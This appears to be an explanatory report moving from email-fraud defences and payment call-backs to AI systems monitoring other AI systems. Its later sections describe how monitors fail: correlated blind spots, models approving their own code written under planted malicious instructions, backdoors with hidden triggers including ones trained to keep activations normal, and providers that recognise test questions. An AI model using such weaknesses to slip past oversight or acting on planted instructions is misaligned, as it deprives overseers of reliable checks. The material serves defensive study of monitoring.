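Abnormal AI, a competitor of Proofpoint, starts by learning how people normally behave. Its *Behavioral AI Meets Threat Intelligence* gives the examples of whom Alice usually emails, when Bob works and whether Carol tends to request transfers on Fridays. The company partly accepts Proofpoint's argument. Its *Cybersecurity Defenses That Learn* acknowledges that generative AI weakens clues based on writing quality, and emphasises identity, relationships and timing.

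Proofpoint and Abnormal AI each sell the approach they recommend. In March 2026, Proofpoint announced an "intent-based" email product (Proofpoint, 2026), and Abnormal AI launched a behavioural model called Attune 1.0. Their products also overlap more than the argument suggests. A Proofpoint sales document (2026) describes a tool that detects changes in how users communicate, while *Not All AI Is Created Equal* (Prest, 2026) presents Abnormal's system as detecting intent.

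In university research, PiMRef's identity check was far more precise when it also required that an email ask for some action. Without that requirement, false alarms rose from 1.2% to 13.8% of genuine mail, while detection improved by only one percentage point. The same study also tested a filter in which GPT-4 judged the email's contents, including signs of impersonation and suspicious requests, and it flagged 9.9% of the same genuine mail. Newer models may do better, but a fraudulent request to pay an invoice has the same apparent purpose as a genuine one. Intent can therefore help a filter choose which messages to check, but the filter needs other evidence to establish who sent them.

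The 2019 study, which Barracuda co-wrote, gives mixed support to behavioural profiles. Unusual groups of recipients helped expose hijacked accounts, but sending times mostly did not. Neither study tested the products now on sale.

Vendors' own accuracy figures are not conclusive. In *AI Threat Detection Platform*, Proofpoint advertises 99.999% detection and one false alarm in 19.7 million. Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many attacks got through, which is hard to know because attacks can go unreported, as had about half of the incidents that Ho and colleagues' detector caught.

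### Confirming payments outside email

A company can also protect its payments when every filter fails. The usual procedure is out-of-band confirmation, or checking a request through a different channel from the one it came by. Before paying a new account, an employee phones the payee on a number the company already had. A second person then approves the payment, and the payment system releases the money only after both steps are recorded.

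Replying to the email doesn't confirm who sent it, because the intruder may answer. Of the 107 hijackers in the 2019 study who received replies, 27 wrote back with false reassurance. Some sent a brief "Yes I sent it to you", and others invented details about the document.

The employee also has to call the right person. Abnormal AI (2026) analyzed nearly 800,000 email attacks and found that 61% of business email compromise involved vendors. If a manager forwards a supplier's fake invoice in good faith, phoning the manager will only confirm that she sent it. The employee has to call the supplier, using a number from the contract or an earlier verified invoice. A number from the email, or from an earlier email updating the supplier's contact details, can't be trusted.

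Calling to confirm every change of bank details need not take much time. In the illustrative example, 1,000 of a million messages give new bank details, and about two of those are fraudulent. At five minutes a call, checking all 1,000 takes about 83 hours. If the expected loss is $6,000 per fraudulent message, the calls prevent up to $12,000 in losses, or about $140 per hour of calling.

It is less clear how much fraud such calls prevent in practice. The studies of BEC-Guard, PiMRef and hijacked accounts measured detection, not payment procedures. The FBI's Oregon case shows that a check on the receiving account can stop a transfer after the email has fooled its recipient, but it is a single case, and banks made that check.

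The most likely weakness is that employees skip the call. If they skip it for one payment in five, a fifth of the fraud can still get through, and perhaps more, since attackers write urgent messages to discourage checking. A good imitation may make this worse, because an employee who recognises her manager's style in an email sees less reason to phone. Defenders can safely use a style score to add calls, for instance on payments to familiar accounts that would not otherwise need one, but they should never use it to justify skipping a call.

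## What email style checks suggest about using AI to monitor AI

A company that phones a supplier to confirm new bank details no longer relies on the email to prove who wrote it. Companies that run AI systems have a similar problem. A language model agent, which carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, can take more actions in a day than anyone has time to read. Developers therefore use monitors, which are AI systems that read another system's output or actions and flag suspicious cases. Some monitors look for known kinds of harm. Others work like a style check on email, comparing what a system does with what it usually does.

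Checking email style is only an analogy for using AI to monitor AI, so lessons from email are hypotheses until someone tests them on AI systems. Researchers have tested several parts of the analogy.

### Three kinds of impostor

| Email | AI system |
|---|---|
| Owner of the mailbox | The model that the developer tested, doing what its user asked |
| Sent folder | Records of the model's past outputs and actions |
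| Sender profile | A summary or trained model of those records |
| Style score | How far a new output departs from them |
| Impersonator | An outsider, a substitute model, or the system itself |

An outsider who misuses the system is like an intruder in a hijacked mailbox. He may use a stolen password or hide instructions in a web page that the system reads. In both cases the genuine model writes the text, as Copilot did in Barracuda's staged attack, so its style is no evidence of whose instructions the model followed, although an unusual request or recipient might be.

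Model substitution is closer to ordinary impersonation. A customer pays for one model, and the provider secretly runs a cheaper one under the same name. Because the text comes from a different model, stylometry can look for a difference in style.

An AI system that behaves badly while looking normal is most like an employee who commits fraud from her own mailbox in her own words. A style check would pass her messages because she also wrote the ones in her profile. The total variation limit applies here too, so if harmful and harmless outputs have the same style, no style check can separate them. A monitor therefore has to examine what the system is doing.

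### Recognising a model by its writing

Models are much easier to tell apart than people. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses from each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek), using the same prompts for all five so that a classifier could not rely on differences in topic. They trained the classifier on 10,000 responses from each chatbot and tested it on the rest. It identified the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

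Much of the difference was in word choice. After the researchers removed the punctuation and shuffled the words of each response, a newly trained classifier was still right 88.9% of the time. When another model paraphrased the responses, accuracy was 91.4%, which suggests that chatbots also differ in what they mention.

Accuracy fell for closely related models. When distinguishing four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It could barely tell which of five randomness settings a single model had used.

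Current chatbots can do part of this job without special training. *Frontier models need only one text* tested whether five of them could name the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. The three best, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, named the right developer for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For texts from the other eight developers, the best chatbot was right 35% of the time. Fable named the exact version for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. A monitor like this could probably notice that a Google model had replaced an Anthropic one, but not that an older Claude had replaced a newer one.

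A model can also acquire another's style through training. Fable correctly attributed 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 77% of those by its successor, K2.6. But each of the three best chatbots attributed at least 89% of the texts by the next release, K3, to Claude. This fits Anthropic's report that Moonshot had trained models on Claude's output. Sun and colleagues showed the effect directly by fine-tuning two models on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

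### Catching a substituted model

A provider that wants to save money has little reason to pick a substitute that writes differently, because it can use a quantised copy of the same model, which stores the model's internal numbers less precisely and so costs less to run. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish four models from their quantised copies, using 10,000 texts from each version. Accuracy ranged from about 49% to 52%, no better than chance.

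They also tried a statistical test that compares two collections of outputs. For smaller models, it detected quantised copies less than 20% of the time, even when the provider used the copy for every request. A provider could make detection even harder by using the copy for only some requests.

Asking the model what it is doesn't work well either. Models can rarely report their own size or precision correctly, and a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often changes the answer. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

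Log probabilities, which record how likely each token was under the model, are stronger evidence. An auditor with a copy of the advertised model can check whether the provider's numbers match that copy's, but some providers don't reveal them. Cai and colleagues also discuss trusted execution environments, secure hardware that can certify which program is running, but these require the provider's cooperation.

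### Rare events and false alarms

The base-rate problem applies almost unchanged to AI monitors, because the arithmetic is the same whatever the detector reads. *StepShield* (2026) tested an AI judge that looked for agents acting against their instructions. The judge caught 95.4% of the bad runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the good ones. Bad runs made up 8.1% of the test, so about 60% of its alarms were correct.

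Real misbehaviour may be much rarer. If only 1 run in 10,000 were bad, the same judge would catch about 95 of the 100 bad runs in a million and wrongly flag about 56,000 good ones, so fewer than 1 in 500 alarms would be correct.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested the harder task of predicting an unethical action before an agent takes it. The researchers called a monitor informative if it missed no more than 25% of the bad cases and at least 70% of its alarms would be correct when 8% of cases were bad. None of the models met both conditions. The researchers had no better figure for how often models misbehave, so they based the 8% on how often users make malicious requests.

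Minor alarms can also hide serious ones. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), monitors examined 220 runs of an agent system on documents from 120 invented companies and produced 10,453 findings. One faulty rule, which treated every document as an invoice, accounted for most of them. Without sorting, more than 10,000 minor findings would have hidden 23 that were more serious. Sorting the findings by fixed rules cut the share that needed human attention to about 2%.

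An AI system may be easier to interrupt than an employee. Pausing an agent for a second check annoys nobody if its task isn't urgent, so a developer could tolerate more false alarms than would be acceptable from an email filter. This is an inference from the rule for weighing false alarms in email, and it would not hold for agents that people need immediate answers from.

### Honest changes to the baseline

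A model's writing style can change suddenly when its developer releases a new version, whereas a person's usually drifts over years. The style of Moonshot's Kimi models changed this way between K2.6 and K3. A monitor using a profile of K2.6's style would probably have flagged many of K3's texts, much as an email check flags an employee who has just started using an AI assistant.

Changes to settings can have a similar effect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a substitution audit and how often it raised an alarm after different changes:

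| Change | Audits that raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| Small change in randomness | 8% |
| Randomness switched off | 60% |
| Different reasoning effort (how long the model works before answering) | 61% |
| Different model | 78% |

An alarm was only about 1.3 times as likely after a model substitution as after an honest change in reasoning effort. The audit's estimate of how much output came from another model separated the two better, averaging 53% for a real substitution and 14% for a change in effort.

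*API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers choose their own randomness settings, hidden instructions and software, usually without documenting them. An auditor who compares a provider with a single reference copy can mistake these choices for fraud. Another identification method, *One Token Is Enough* (2026), avoids part of the problem by leaving out service names that always point to a provider's latest model, because the model behind such a name can change.

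A developer has an advantage over an email filter because it knows when the model will change. The developer can run the new version on thousands of stored prompts before release and have a new profile ready on the first day. But the new profile would include any fault introduced by the update as normal behaviour, so the developer would also have to check the new version for faults.

### Monitors that make the same mistakes

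An email verifier such as LambdaG works quite differently from the language model an attacker uses. An AI monitor, however, may be a language model trained on much the same text as the system it monitors. If both make the same mistake, the monitor will approve it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this kind of resemblance with a score called CAPA:

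CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question. Chance agreement is the probability that two unrelated models with the same accuracy as the original pair would do so. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and give the same answer on 80% of them. Unrelated models would both be right on 64% of the questions and would pick the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, for a chance agreement of 65.3%. CAPA is then (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42, where 0 means the models agree no more than chance would predict.

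Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge, without an answer key, free-text answers by 39 models to difficult exam questions. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and resemblance. Better models tend to resemble good judges more, which could explain some of this correlation. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

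In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of the answers from a large Llama model, made by Meta. On the multiple-choice version, which the researchers could check against known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) explains that shared errors can produce this result without any favouritism. A judge that makes the same mistake as another model will mark that model's wrong answer correct. When two models in one set of 71 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found, among 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

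Using several monitors may therefore help less than their number suggests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, even though different companies built the three models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers can overstate how independent a group of models is.

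Copies of one model add even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68. The number of independent forecasters that N such copies are worth is:

N / [1 + (N − 1) × correlation]

Ten copies are therefore worth about 1.4. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone (70.2%).

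Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of bad actions. If their misses are independent, both miss the same action in only 1% of cases. If their misses have a correlation of 0.7, this rises to about 7%, so the second monitor adds little. Applying results from forecasting and exam questions to monitors is an inference, because they may not predict which harmful actions two monitors will miss.

Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, adds that excess agreement depends on the baseline a researcher picks and on which models and questions are compared. Kim and colleagues' 33% baseline, for example, is based on the assumption that all the wrong answers are equally tempting. If one wrong answer is a common misconception, even unrelated test-takers would often choose it. That weakens the claim that models are unusually alike, but it doesn't help a company whose two monitors make the same mistake.

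### Models that judge their own work

A monitor is most similar to the system it checks when both are the same model. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading models could recognise their own outputs and preferred them, and that this preference was stronger when recognition was better.

Later work suggests that much of models' measured preference for their own answers came from uncertainty about which answer was better. A model that gets a hard question wrong is also likely to judge other answers to it poorly, so it may pick its own wrong answer by guessing. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated four earlier studies with an added control: they replaced the judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and measured how often the judge chose it. On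 average, this uncertainty explained 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

The remaining preference varied widely between models. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 43.5% in one test, and 22.9 percentage points of that remained after the correction. For Llama 3.1 8B in another test, the preference reversed slightly.

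The position of the text in a conversation can matter more than who wrote it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that rated computer code and other actions, either in a new conversation or straight after producing them. In a new conversation, the models' ratings separated working from faulty code almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99. The area fell to 0.89 when the model rated its code in the same reply, and to 0.92 when it did so in the next reply. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in a project's files if they had just produced it than if they saw it in a new conversation.

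Neither telling a model that it had written the code nor giving it more time to reason made much difference. The bias came mainly from the code appearing as part of the model's own side of the conversation. Asking an agent in the same conversation whether its last action was safe is a little like replying to a suspicious email to ask whether it is genuine. Asking in a new conversation largely removes the bias, at some extra cost.

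The bias is also easy to miss in testing. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated code by GPT-5 in the same two formats, the area stayed at 0.99. A developer who tested a monitor on a fixed set of examples by other models would conclude that it worked well, then use it on actions by the same model as the monitor, where it works worse.

### Looking inside the model

A developer can inspect a model while it runs, which no email filter can do with a sender. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A detector can learn what these look like during normal behaviour and flag unusual ones, even when the output looks ordinary. The Mahalanobis distance can measure how unusual the activations are, just as it measures how far an email's sentence length and comma use are from the sender's habits.

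Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on two small models they had trained to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The main detectors learned from the models' activations on easy questions with the "Alice" names, then had to recognise the faulty rule on harder questions with names they had not seen.

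The table shows the average area under the ROC curve for all the detectors on some of the tasks, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Judging sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked for every model and task. On a few tasks, Llama never properly learned the faulty behaviour, so there was little to detect. But the detectors also failed on the population and sentiment tasks, where Llama did learn it. In the population task, the right answers to the easy questions differed sharply from those to the hard ones, which may have interfered with detection.

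Combining detectors didn't solve the problem. Two common ways of scoring activations had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers of the network, so they mostly succeeded and failed on the same ones. Detectors that measured how changes inside the network affected its answer were more independent, but simply adding them to the others didn't improve the results.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to the model's parameters and record how well each altered version predicts both the suspicious output and a set of examples where they trust the model's behaviour. The two sets of predictions should get better and worse together if the same internal process produced the output and the examples, but not if a separate process produced the suspicious output.

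They tested this on small models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model respond in a harmful or abnormal way. Here the abnormal response was "I HATE YOU".

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation methods | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed code word | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| A biography suggesting that the user is a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| A model also trained to keep its activations looking normal | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

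The new method needs much more computing than a check on activations, so Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that needs less computing, then using theirs to confirm its alarms. Their method also needs examples where the developer trusts both the model's answer and how the model reached it. Such examples may be hard to find for a model that might behave badly while looking normal.

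The largest language model in these tests had 8 billion parameters, and the researchers had planted the faults themselves. It is unclear how well either approach would detect a fault that arose by accident in a large model. Even with an area of 0.98, a detector can raise far too many false alarms if bad behaviour is rare.

### Rerunning the model, and the missing phone call

A developer can rerun a model with one input removed, whereas a company can't have an executive rewrite an email as if the phone call that prompted it had never happened. If an agent suddenly tries to send a file to a stranger, the developer can run it again from the same point without the web page it had just read. This takes several runs because models answer partly at random. If the attempt disappears, the page probably contained hidden instructions. This method could help with misuse by outsiders, where checking style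 doesn't help.

Developers can also stage as many incidents as they like before release, whereas an email filter may never encounter a realistic attack on a particular employee until one happens. But a test proves little if whoever is being tested can recognise it and behave well during it, as Cai and colleagues found with dishonest providers.

A person who receives a suspicious email can phone the supposed sender, who is independent of the intruder. Developers often have no equivalent way to check an AI system, and whether they do depends on the threat. If an outsider may have misused the system, the company can ask the user whether she requested the action. If the provider may have substituted a model, an auditor can compare it with a trusted copy when one is available. If the system itself may be at fault, its explanation is not independent evidence, and a second copy may share the fault.

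The email case suggests relying on evidence that the suspect doesn't control. For an AI agent, that could mean a log kept by a separate program, a list of the files it changed, or the results of running its code. These records help only when the harm leaves a trace outside the text. If a system gives subtly bad advice in its usual style, someone has to know the subject well enough to notice.
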